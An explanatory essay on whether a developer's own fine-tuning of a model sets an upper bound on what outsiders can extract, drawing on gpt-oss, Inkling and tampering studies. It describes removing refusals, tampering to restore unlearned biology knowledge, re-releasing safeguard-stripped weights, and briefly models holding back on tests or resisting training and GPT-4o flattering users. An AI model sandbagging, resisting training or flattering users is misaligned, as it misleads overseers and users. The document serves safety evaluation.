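# Does a developer's own fine-tuning set an upper bound on what others can get from its model?

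## What a fine-tuning evaluation measures and what the upper-bound claim says

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies fine-tune general language models to make coding assistants or customer-service agents. The same procedure can make a model better at breaking into computer networks or at troubleshooting laboratory work with a dangerous virus. A developer about to release a model therefore has to estimate how capable the model could become if someone else retrained it to cause harm. This estimate matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and retrain their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer cannot recall them.

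One way a developer can estimate what outsiders could get from its model is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks first. If the result still falls short of the level its safety policy treats as dangerous, the developer concludes that outsiders will not get past that level either. OpenAI argued this way when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The company reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model had stayed below its "High" danger level even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it also ran a fine-tuning study to find worst-case capabilities before it published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026.

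Using the developer's result to judge what others can achieve depends on the upper-bound claim, the assumption that no outside actor will reach a higher score than the developer did with its own fine-tuning.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Evaluators can seldom test for catastrophic harms directly. For example, a realistic trial of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous and probably illegal. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require some of the same skills. In biology, a proxy task may be to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol or to answer questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. In cybersecurity, evaluators often use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a deliberately vulnerable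 program to retrieve hidden text. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, and evaluators often compare it with human experts' score on the same tasks.

They then compare the score with a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards or no release. Developers write these thresholds in words. For biology, OpenAI's High level begins where a model gives novices meaningful "counterfactual" help in creating known biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could have had without it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has a higher level, Critical. In a 2026 statement, OpenAI said a model could reach that level by finding and building working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. These thresholds are tied to severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*,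 the policy that sets the levels, defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

None of these definitions contains a test score, so evaluators have to choose a test as a proxy and decide which score counts as the threshold. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this as one of the hardest parts of an assessment. A common solution is to use expert performance as the threshold. If a novice working with the model does well below expert level on a key technical task, evaluators infer that the task is still an obstacle to an attack. That inference can be wrong if the experts picked the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker combines the model with a second one that is strong where the first is weak. These doubts apply to every capability evaluation, and the upper-bound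 claim does not settle them. The claim concerns only how much other people can raise the score, given the chosen proxy and threshold.

Some developers also measure a new model against those already available. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, drew up a policy in December 2026 that sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek may release a model below the strongest existing open-weight model, but one that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis and approval. For the top tier, models that match or exceed the leading models of any kind, DeepSeek would publish weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. The policy's standing is uncertain because the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day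 after it went up, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### Why the released model's score can mislead

Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and tests count a refusal as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper that informed the decision to release gpt-oss. The released model scored 0.0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it would not answer them, while a fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. They fault earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from the refusal rate of the released version, which a determined attacker does not have to use.

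A model may fail a task because it refuses, but also because the prompt was clumsy or because it lacked a tool it could have used. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the protocol, the gains that research has found from elicitation are comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. An evaluator who skips elicitation will underestimate the model, perhaps badly.

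Testers cannot try every possible input, so the worst behaviour they find by varying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. Che and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and propose that evaluators also change the model's weights or internal activity.

Changing a model's weights can remove its refusals, which uncovers ability it already had, and can also teach it to do better at the dangerous task. Evaluators often begin by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but either was never trained to refuse or has had its refusals trained away. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for example, describes using "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what Inkling could do without safeguards. A low score from such a variant is better evidence of low ability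 than a low score from the public model, but it doesn't show how much someone with good data and a training budget could add.

### Methods of fine-tuning and kinds of access

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers, word by word. In a specialised field, the examples may have to come from expensive experts. The model also learns to follow the approach used in the examples, even where another would suit it better.

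In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Capture-the-flag challenges suit this well because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. The model may discover strategies that no demonstrator wrote down, but it can also miss a good strategy, because training cannot reward what the model never tries.

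Low-rank adapters make either method cheaper. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. The trainer leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This saves enough memory to let people fine-tune a model when they could not afford to update all of it, though so small a correction may capture less than full training would.

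What outsiders can do also depends on how they access the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use any method, unmonitored, for as long as their hardware allows. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data but never holds the weights. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, Tinker, where customers also supply their own training procedures. The company argues that the ceiling on misuse is higher than with ordinary access through an interface but lower than with released weights, because the host can monitor use, keep guardrails in place and cut a customer off. Inkling is available both through Tinker and as a download, so anyone can avoid the host's controls by downloading it. Someone who steals weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads them, and might also obtain versions that the developer never meant to publish, such as a helpful-only model.

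### The claim in symbols

Fix one test, and let S(E) be the score that a model reaches on it after a fine-tuning effort E. An effort has five components:

- the checkpoint it starts from, meaning a saved version of the model from a particular stage of its training
- the data
- the compute
- the training method
- the search, meaning how many settings, prompts and tools the trainer tries in looking for the best combination

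The developer makes its own effort, E_dev, and reports S_dev = S(E_dev).

Now take an outside actor a. By date t, some set of efforts is open to that actor, limited by money, skill, access and what other people have published. Let M_a(t) be the highest S(E) in that set. Nobody can observe M_a(t) before release. What the developer has is S_dev, a score that one particular effort achieved, and an achieved score shows only that the model's capability is at least that high. The upper-bound claim turns this around:

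S_dev ≥ M_a(t), for every relevant actor a and every relevant date t.

The upper-bound claim is false if even one actor does better than the developer on any date. For downloaded weights, M_a(t) can rise over time but cannot fall, because an actor keeps whatever has already worked and can add newer methods or download a fine-tuned version posted by someone more skilled.

A release decision can rest on something weaker. The inability claim is the claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. With T as the danger threshold on the same test, it needs only

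M_a(t) < T, for every relevant actor a and every relevant date t.

If the upper-bound claim is true and the developer's best measured score, S_dev, is below the danger threshold, T, then the inability claim is also true. The inability claim doesn't imply the upper-bound claim, because outsiders could beat the developer's score and still stay below the threshold. The shortfall is the amount by which an outsider beats the developer's score, M_a(t) − S_dev. The upper-bound claim rules out any positive shortfall, while the inability claim only requires the shortfall to be smaller than the safety margin, T − S_dev.

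In its model card, OpenAI asked whether adversarial actors could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level, which is a question about M_a(t). It answered with evidence about S_dev, namely that its own fine-tuned versions had not reached that level. Drawing a conclusion about M_a(t) from S_dev requires either the upper-bound claim or a margin wide enough to cover the likely shortfall. DeepSeek's condition for its top tier relies on such a margin, and whether a given margin is "sufficient" depends on how large a shortfall one expects.

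Suppose a test has 100 laboratory problems and the developer sets the threshold T at 70. The released model refuses most of the questions and scores 15. After fine-tuning, the developer gets it to 58, which leaves a margin of 12 points. A year later, an outside group with better data reaches 65. The upper-bound claim was wrong by 7 points, but the inability claim still holds. If the developer had reached 66, leaving a margin of 4, an outside group that did 7 points better would have scored 73, which is over the threshold. The margin also has to allow for chance variation in the score. With 100 independent problems, the usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 58 extends about ten points either way, which is most of the 12-point margin.

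### The premises behind it

An outsider might overtake the developer on any component of the fine-tuning effort, so the developer has to defend each one. It must have used enough data, compute and search that more would add little. If the score was still rising when the developer stopped, anyone who continues the work may exceed it.

For the upper bound to hold, the developer must also have started from the right checkpoint. It can choose among versions that the public never sees, which should help, but not if it tunes one that responds poorly to training while outsiders can obtain one that responds well.

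The developer then has to beat the best result that any relevant outsider can get, including outsiders it can't name. How hard this is depends heavily on who counts as "relevant". The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their elicitation to what likely adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. A narrower description of the attacker makes the claim easier to satisfy but less informative about the attackers who might actually appear.

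Finally, the upper-bound claim holds only if no important new technique appears during the period it covers. The developer can test only with the methods it has at the time, while an outsider with the weights can wait for better ones. This premise is the hardest to support with an experiment run before release, so some evaluators leave a margin for later techniques or give their results an expiry date.

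## The view that a developer can out-train the outsiders who matter

Supporters of the upper-bound claim need to show only that the developer fine-tuned its model better than the people likely to misuse it could, not that it found the best possible way to do so. Most of those people have little money and no experience of training large models, while a leading developer has plenty of both. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. In the model card, it said it ran the biology tests under "maximum elicitation conditions designed to test the upper-bound capabilities of the model", although it called the hacking scores likely lower bounds.

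### A red team as a stand-in for attackers

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer gives the general form of the argument in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. He defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance, which is stricter than the usual sense of getting the best performance one can. He then asks what would have to be true for a real procedure to meet that definition.

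The answer depends on which risk the evaluator is testing for. The model itself might hold back during tests and behave dangerously later, and Clymer calls ruling this out "generalization-bounding elicitation". Or a person might prompt, fine-tune or equip the model until it becomes dangerous. Estimating the most such a person could achieve is "human-bounding elicitation", the kind that matters for the upper-bound claim. Evaluators cannot run the test with real terrorists, so they use a red team, a group that plays the attackers. This works if the red team is at least as dangerous as the people it replaces.

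Clymer judges whether a developer can out-train outsiders by comparing the labour and skill of the two groups. In his example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists, who plan attacks without an organisation. The team probably has more members than there are lone wolves in total, and each member is probably more skilled than a lone wolf. Counting all the lone wolves together overstates their capability, since people who work alone do not pool their results.

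The comparison depends heavily on the opponent. A hundred people working for three months put in 25 person-years. A single attacker would need 25 years to match that, but a company with 200 engineers could do it in under seven weeks.

Lone attackers can also use the better methods that academics, hobbyists and companies keep publishing for fine-tuning models and connecting them to tools. Clymer grants that his contractors are not more competent than that whole community. He replies that the red team can read the same research as the terrorists, so a new method helps both sides and the team stays ahead. He limits this reply to deployments that do not change, so it does not cover papers published after the red team has finished.

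The reply is also weaker against models that experts have already fine-tuned and posted online than against published methods. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to run. The lone wolf's own labour and skill then hardly matter, so the red team has to beat the best team whose work he can download, a much harder comparison than the one in Clymer's example.

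Even a clear advantage in labour and skill does not establish the upper-bound claim, because a capable team may stop early. Let M_dev be the highest score the developer could reach with its staff, data, money and methods. Clymer's comparison supports M_dev ≥ M_a(t), where M_a(t) is, as before, the best score open to an outside actor by date t. What the developer reports is S_dev, the score from the effort it actually made, and S_dev may be well below M_dev. The upper-bound claim therefore requires

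M_dev − S_dev ≤ M_dev − M_a(t).

The developer's score is an upper bound on the outsider's only if the potential the developer left unused is no larger than its lead over the outsider. Suppose the developer could reach 66 and the outsider could reach 58, a lead of 8 points. If the developer stops at 60, it has left 6 points unused and its score is still a valid bound. If it stops at 55, it has left 11 points unused and the outsider can beat it despite being less capable. Clymer's comparison is evidence about the size of the lead, so the premise that the developer used enough data, compute and search needs separate support.

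### What the developer has that outsiders lack

OpenAI's version of the argument relies less on headcount than on methods and data. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning techniques, running on the same software that trains its reasoning models. An outsider would have to build an equivalent from public tools. OpenAI also had training material that nobody else could download, including in-house biology questions and the browsing exercises it had used to train Deep Research, its web-research product. It could also use an unreleased precursor of its o3 model to write worked solutions to hacking challenges.

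These advantages support the premise that the developer can beat outsiders on training method. The support is weaker for data, because good training examples for dangerous tasks depend on expertise beyond machine learning. A developer probably knows more about reinforcement learning than a criminal hacking group does, but the group may know more about breaking into networks.

Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have, which they say helps them estimate an upper bound on how much a novice could gain. The inference is reasonable if the novice does the fine-tuning, but the threshold they were testing against concerns the person who uses the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and such a person could use a model that an expert had tuned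 and posted online.

OpenAI's other argument is that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks before release. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected further training to bring targeted improvements in particular high-risk areas, but no dramatic shift in general ability. On this view, the original training already made the easy gains, so another team using similar methods will find fewer of them.

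If this is right, it limits every outsider, even those with more labour and skill than the developer, and it supports the premise that more of the same training would add little. It would not limit someone who trained the model in a very different way. It also gives little reassurance about a base model (the version after pre-training but before the developer teaches it to follow instructions), because an outsider who starts from one can still make the easy gains.

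### Why general competence is hard to add

Further training on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues examined the model's failures and found that most had little to do with computer security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in operating the tools, used hints poorly, and gave up too soon on approaches that might have worked. Because gpt-oss had already had a great deal of training in general multi-step work, the team was not surprised that training on hacking alone failed to fix these weaknesses.

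A gap in knowledge is easier to repair than a gap in skill. If a model does not know how a file format works, a few documents or a web search can supply the answer. But judging when to abandon a line of attack is a skill that applies in thousands of different situations, and a trainer with a few hundred hacking puzzles can show the model only a small number of them. An attacker with a similarly narrow dataset should therefore have the same difficulty as the developer, even with somewhat better puzzles.

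Unlike a comparison of resources, this argument gives a reason for the low score, but it applies only to narrow training. A company that sells coding agents has a strong commercial reason to train its model on long, varied tasks so that the model manages its time and tools well. That training could also make the model better at attacks, even if the company has no interest in them. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that dangerous capabilities could arise as a by-product of benign fine-tuning.

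Some of these failures may be fixable without training. A program wrapped around the model could keep track of progress and hand subtasks to other agents. Wallace and colleagues used simpler set-ups, and they list this as one reason their study may have underestimated the model.

The argument is also less useful in biology. They point out that many harmful capabilities there come from combining knowledge about the world, and that further pre-training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add to what fine-tuning achieved.

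### Actors outside the comparison

Tse and colleagues sort outsiders into four groups by what they can do with a set of weights:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- Skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the full model and build agents around it.
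- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, proprietary data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

A leading developer's red team should beat ordinary users and skilled developers, and probably most professional teams. By definition, it has no advantage over well-resourced actors. Tse and colleagues nonetheless want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it.

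At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues assumed a less capable attacker, excluding rival laboratories and any state that could build a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. Excluding them is defensible, because a laboratory that can build an equivalent model gains little from downloading one, so the release adds little to the harm it could do. But that is no reason to expect the laboratory to score lower than OpenAI if it did fine-tune the weights. It might do so for commercial reasons and publish the result, which would give people with far fewer resources the improved model.

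A much smaller company could have a similar effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the new weights for others to build on (METR, 2025). OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such cases because they fell outside OpenAI's description of the attacker.

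States pose a different problem because they may have better data than the developer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, gives the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on better demonstrations can produce a more capable model, so an evaluator without that database has weaker evidence about what a state could achieve.

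The developer's advantage is more convincing against an isolated bioterrorist than against a government's hacking unit. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about terrorism by non-state actors, so a state's private data has little bearing on it. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers, who are more likely to have data of this kind.

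Developers can try to compensate for the actors they cannot match. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, asks them to show that a red team is "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users. They must first work out who those users might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Developers do not always publish this step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that calls for extrapolating from the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers. The review credits the policy for the principle but notes that the policy could say more about what those resources are.

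A developer can also compensate by giving its red team extra advantages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes doing this in tests of safeguards against misuse, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. A developer could apply the same idea to fine-tuning, for instance by giving the red team training data that no likely attacker could obtain.

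Developers can also leave a wider safety margin. *Safety Cases* suggests testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task, since a model that fails those is probably far from managing the real one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends conservative thresholds where a state may have better data than the developer. A developer that relies on a margin is in effect replacing the upper-bound claim with the weaker claim that the model can't do the dangerous task.

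### Evidence that would refute the view

An outside team would most plainly refute this view by fine-tuning the released weights and beating the developer's score on the same test, with the same tools and number of attempts. But if that team had more labour and skill than the red team, Clymer's comparison would have predicted its success, so the result would not refute his reasoning. A win by a smaller and less skilled team would be more damaging, because it would suggest either that the red team had stopped too early or that labour and skill are poor guides to who can get the most out of a model.

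OpenAI's expectation that outsiders would make only targeted gains would be wrong if they greatly improved a heavily post-trained model across many unrelated skills. The argument from general competence would fail if training on hacking tasks alone fixed a model's poor time management and clumsy tool use. If a better program around the model fixed these weaknesses without any training, the model itself might still have them, but they would no longer protect anyone.

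The absence of such results is weak evidence for the view. People who fine-tune a model to attack others have little reason to publish their scores, and honest researchers cannot always run the developer's tests. OpenAI has not published its questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, for example, so an outside group could not show that it had beaten OpenAI's score on them. The hacking challenges came from public sources, so outsiders could more easily refute the view in cybersecurity than in biology.

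## The view that it is only a lower bound, and the view that it holds for a time

A developer's red team, however strong, can report only what it tried and the best score it reached. Sceptics of the upper-bound claim argue that such a report can show that a model has a capability, but never that it lacks one. Others accept this argument but still find the score useful as an estimate that applies to certain attackers for a certain time and may be wrong.

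### What one failed search shows

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no evaluation can set an upper bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed after further training, with better tools, or when used in a way nobody has tried. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best approach, and Barnett and Thiergart do not think more thorough testing of the same kind would give them one.

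If a developer had tried everything an outsider could try, its score, S_dev, would be at least as high as the outsider's best, M_a(t). But a fine-tuning run involves many choices, and the options multiply. With six options each for the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training method, the number of steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A team that completes 200 runs has tried under 3% of them, and a seventh dataset would add another 1,296. Similar settings often give similar scores, so the team learns more from 200 well-chosen runs than that percentage suggests, but it learns little about kinds of data or methods it never tried.

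Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from hacking. In the first results on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let data spill past the memory reserved for it. Another project, Naptime, then put the same model inside a better program with better tools, and the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The example shows that a light effort can greatly underestimate what a model can do. It is weaker evidence about a developer that has spent months trying to get the highest score it can, because the 5% did not come from that kind of effort.

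A developer can work hard and still miss a capability. *Safety Cases*, whose first author is Clymer, lists several ways this can happen in supervised fine-tuning. The model might be able to do the task using a strategy missing from the examples. The training process might settle on a poor solution, or the examples might be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. *Safety Cases* describes the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning as poorly understood. The final score does not reveal these failures, since a score of 58 could result from poor data or from the limit of the model's ability. The developer also chooses when to stop, and a company waiting to release a product has reasons to stop early.

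### Worst-case estimates under tampering

Someone who holds a model's weights can do more than fine-tune them. Researchers call any change to a model's weights or internal activity "tampering". In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026, first released in 2025), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that testing every attack to estimate the worst that tampering could do would take a prohibitive amount of computing. Even ordinary fine-tuning varies in its learning rate, length and algorithm, and the contents of the dataset have a large effect on the result. Researchers do not yet know which of these variations an evaluator must test and which are redundant.

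Most tampering research has dealt with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that other changes can also weaken a model's safety, such as deleting some of its weights, storing them at lower precision or merging the model with another one. A developer that tests only fine-tuning therefore misses some of what an attacker could do.

They are less certain how far a lack of data would limit an attacker. Some models now resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but running that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether an attacker would struggle to obtain the training data, and much of the case for the developer's advantage depends on the answer.

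Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. They add that testing helpful-only models and making small changes to weights reduce the tendency to underestimate those risks but do not remove it. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of both this report and the paper on open-weight models, so their conclusions are not independent.

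Better tools would help with part of the problem. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many known attacks in one toolkit, so evaluators can run them the same way on different models, though no toolkit can include attacks that haven't been invented yet. Its safety scores measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering, which is less useful for judging whether training has added a dangerous skill.

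### More informative than prompting, but no ceiling

Sceptics still see some value in fine-tuning tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* shows how much prompting alone can miss. Che and colleagues applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. These methods try to remove chosen knowledge from a model, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. They saved the model at eight points under each method and added one model that another group had published, which gave them 65 models to test. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

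The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After one of the unlearning methods, it answered 24% correctly. The best prompt attack raised this to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have missed most of the accuracy that could be recovered. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

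Fine-tuning was a less reliable upper bound when the attack was unfamiliar. The British government's AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that it kept from the researchers building the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on only 60 of the 65 models. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%, so the fine-tuning score was not an upper bound even on what prompting could achieve. An evaluator can run both kinds of attack and keep the higher score, but that score reflects only the attacks the evaluator has.

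Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, on versions of a single small model. A developer would have trained for far longer and might well have passed 75%. The experiment was also easier than a developer's task because the researchers knew that the knowledge had been there. The original model had scored 70%, so they could judge each attack by how close it came to that score. A developer trying to find the most its new model could ever do has no such score for comparison.

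One of their findings gives some support to using these tests as estimates. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. If so, the attacks an evaluator has tried provide some information about those it has not. It is unclear how far this extends to attacks that do not exist yet.

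### An estimate with conditions attached

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to judge misuse, evaluators only need to find more than attackers would, not everything a model could do. The middle view builds on this concession. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could manage this in principle, especially against amateurs, but that attackers would be in essentially the same position as evaluators if the weights were public or stolen. That is true of access to the model, but less true of the staff, data and software that a developer keeps.

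The middle view can be written as

M_a(t) ≤ S_dev + Δ, for every actor a in a named group, using a stated kind of access, until a stated date.

Here Δ is an allowance for how far those actors might beat the developer. The upper-bound claim sets Δ at zero for every relevant actor and date. The conditional view requires only that S_dev + Δ < T, meaning that the allowance is smaller than the safety margin. A developer whose test result covered criminals using its hosted service over the next six months could not reuse that result for a government with a copy of the weights.

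OpenAI's own wording sometimes comes close to this view. OpenAI described its biology tests as aimed at "upper-bound capabilities", but it also wrote in the gpt-oss model card that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could modify the model, which is a weaker standard than establishing an upper bound.

In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because a tampering test also reports a score that somebody achieved. It therefore raises the lower bound, usually bringing it closer to the true maximum. Their advice makes more sense if the result is treated as an estimate. They do treat it that way elsewhere, since they want a different safety margin for open-weight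 models and wider uncertainty around estimates of the remaining risk.

Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing buildings to bear several times their expected load. Engineers can choose that margin sensibly because they have a long record of loads and failures. Fine-tuning evaluations have almost no such record. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines Lab's study of Inkling adds a second case, but two are far too few to show how large Δ usually is.

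### Choosing the margin

METR (2024) built an allowance into an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out long tasks on their own. The evaluator measures the model's score, then raises it to account for what might happen after the decision, such as several more months of elicitation or, if the developer plans to publish the weights, fine-tuning by other people. The evaluator then compares the adjusted score with the danger threshold. Tse and colleagues instead lower the threshold for open-weight models. For a measured score S_dev, a threshold T and an allowance Δ, the two methods are equivalent, because S_dev + Δ < T is the same condition as S_dev < T − Δ. With a score of 58 and a threshold of 70, an allowance of 7 points permits release and an allowance of 15 does not.

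Choosing Δ is hard. METR tried to measure it by improving agents built on GPT-4. Its own work raised their score on a set of general tasks by 8 percentage points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. METR warned that the true figure could be larger, partly because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's hosted service.

Its companion guidelines are more detailed and treat each failure according to its cause. If the cause was something another team could easily fix, such as a refusal or a software bug, the evaluator fixes it or counts the attempt as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea and training did not help, the attempt still counts as a failure. Between these, METR places a third kind of failure, which it calls a tradeoff. This kind is easy to fix for any particular task, but the fix may make the model worse at others.

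METR's examples of tradeoffs include poor use of time and giving up too early, two of the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues could not train out of gpt-oss. A developer testing across many challenges may find no fix that works for all of them, and under the guidelines it could then leave the failures uncorrected. An attacker with one target needs a fix only for that target, so these failures may hinder the attacker less than the average score suggests. METR calls its categories reasoned guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

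The guidelines also ask evaluators to state on record that they do not expect another team to improve much on the score and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the forecast with what the model did. If evaluators did this routinely, they would gradually build up the record of misses needed to choose Δ sensibly.

A model with a very wide safety margin does not need to be measured precisely. METR's protocol scores a model by roughly how long a human would need for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, and METR named one hour as a cautious limit. Below that, it thought it unlikely that using the model, or even scaling it up fourfold, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and his co-authors also ask developers to show a large margin. They think GPT-2, an early OpenAI language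 model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they find it difficult to rule out that later advances, such as better tools around a model, will make AI systems dangerous. Developers of the strongest models no longer have a margin like GPT-2's. According to Bengio and colleagues, several of them report that they can no longer rule out high levels of biological or cyber risk. With so little margin left, an error of a few points in Δ can change the decision.

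### Testing again, and what that requires

METR says that if a developer's team spends a month on elicitation without success, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR also cautions that the team might have missed a simple trick, or that progress in the field might later make the gains easy. A safety margin can cover some of the risk that the team missed something, and the usual response to progress in the field is to test again.

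Clymer accepts that a red team probably cannot stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. If that community finds much better ways to train models or connect them to tools, a model that is already public could become far more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. He suggests that developers forecast how much capabilities will improve and monitor the improvement by repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Each evaluation treats current conditions as fixed, so the red team has to match only what attackers can do at that time.

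Repeating the test also reduces the allowance a developer needs, because the developer only has to forecast as far as the next test. Suppose the score is 58, the threshold is 70, and better methods add one point a month. A developer that tests every three months would get scores of 61, 64 and then 67. At 67, it could see that the model might reach the threshold by the next test, and could restrict access.

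Tse and colleagues list changes that should lead a developer to test again:

- new training data
- new methods of training after the initial stage
- a change to the model's architecture
- new abilities to use tools or act as an agent
- a different form of release

The developer controls most of the items on this list. The list does not include a better fine-tuning method or dataset published by someone else, although either could raise the score of an unchanged model. A developer that followed the list strictly could miss the kind of progress that worries Clymer.

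Clymer's second remedy works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can still apply the newest methods and discover that the score has passed the threshold, but it cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after an update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

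Tse and colleagues accept this limit. They say that if a developer finds after release that an open-weight model belongs in their highest risk category, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Testing the model again could warn people who defend computer networks, or persuade the developer to withhold its next model, but it can't bring the released model back within the margin. For open weights, the original allowance therefore has to cover all the progress people make while the model is useful to an attacker. That period may end when a stronger model becomes freely available, but by then the developer's score no longer matters much either.

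Releasing a model in stages delays the step a developer can't undo, which is publishing the weights. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. It could have acted on a bad result at either of the first two stages.

### Where the three views part

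Supporters of the upper-bound claim, sceptics and people who take the conditional view can all accept the score that a developer publishes. They disagree about what they would find if they could answer these questions:

- Had the score stopped rising when the developer ended its effort, and would a different kind of data or training have started it rising again?
- Does fine-tuning mostly uncover abilities that a model already has, or can an outsider with good data add dangerous new ones?
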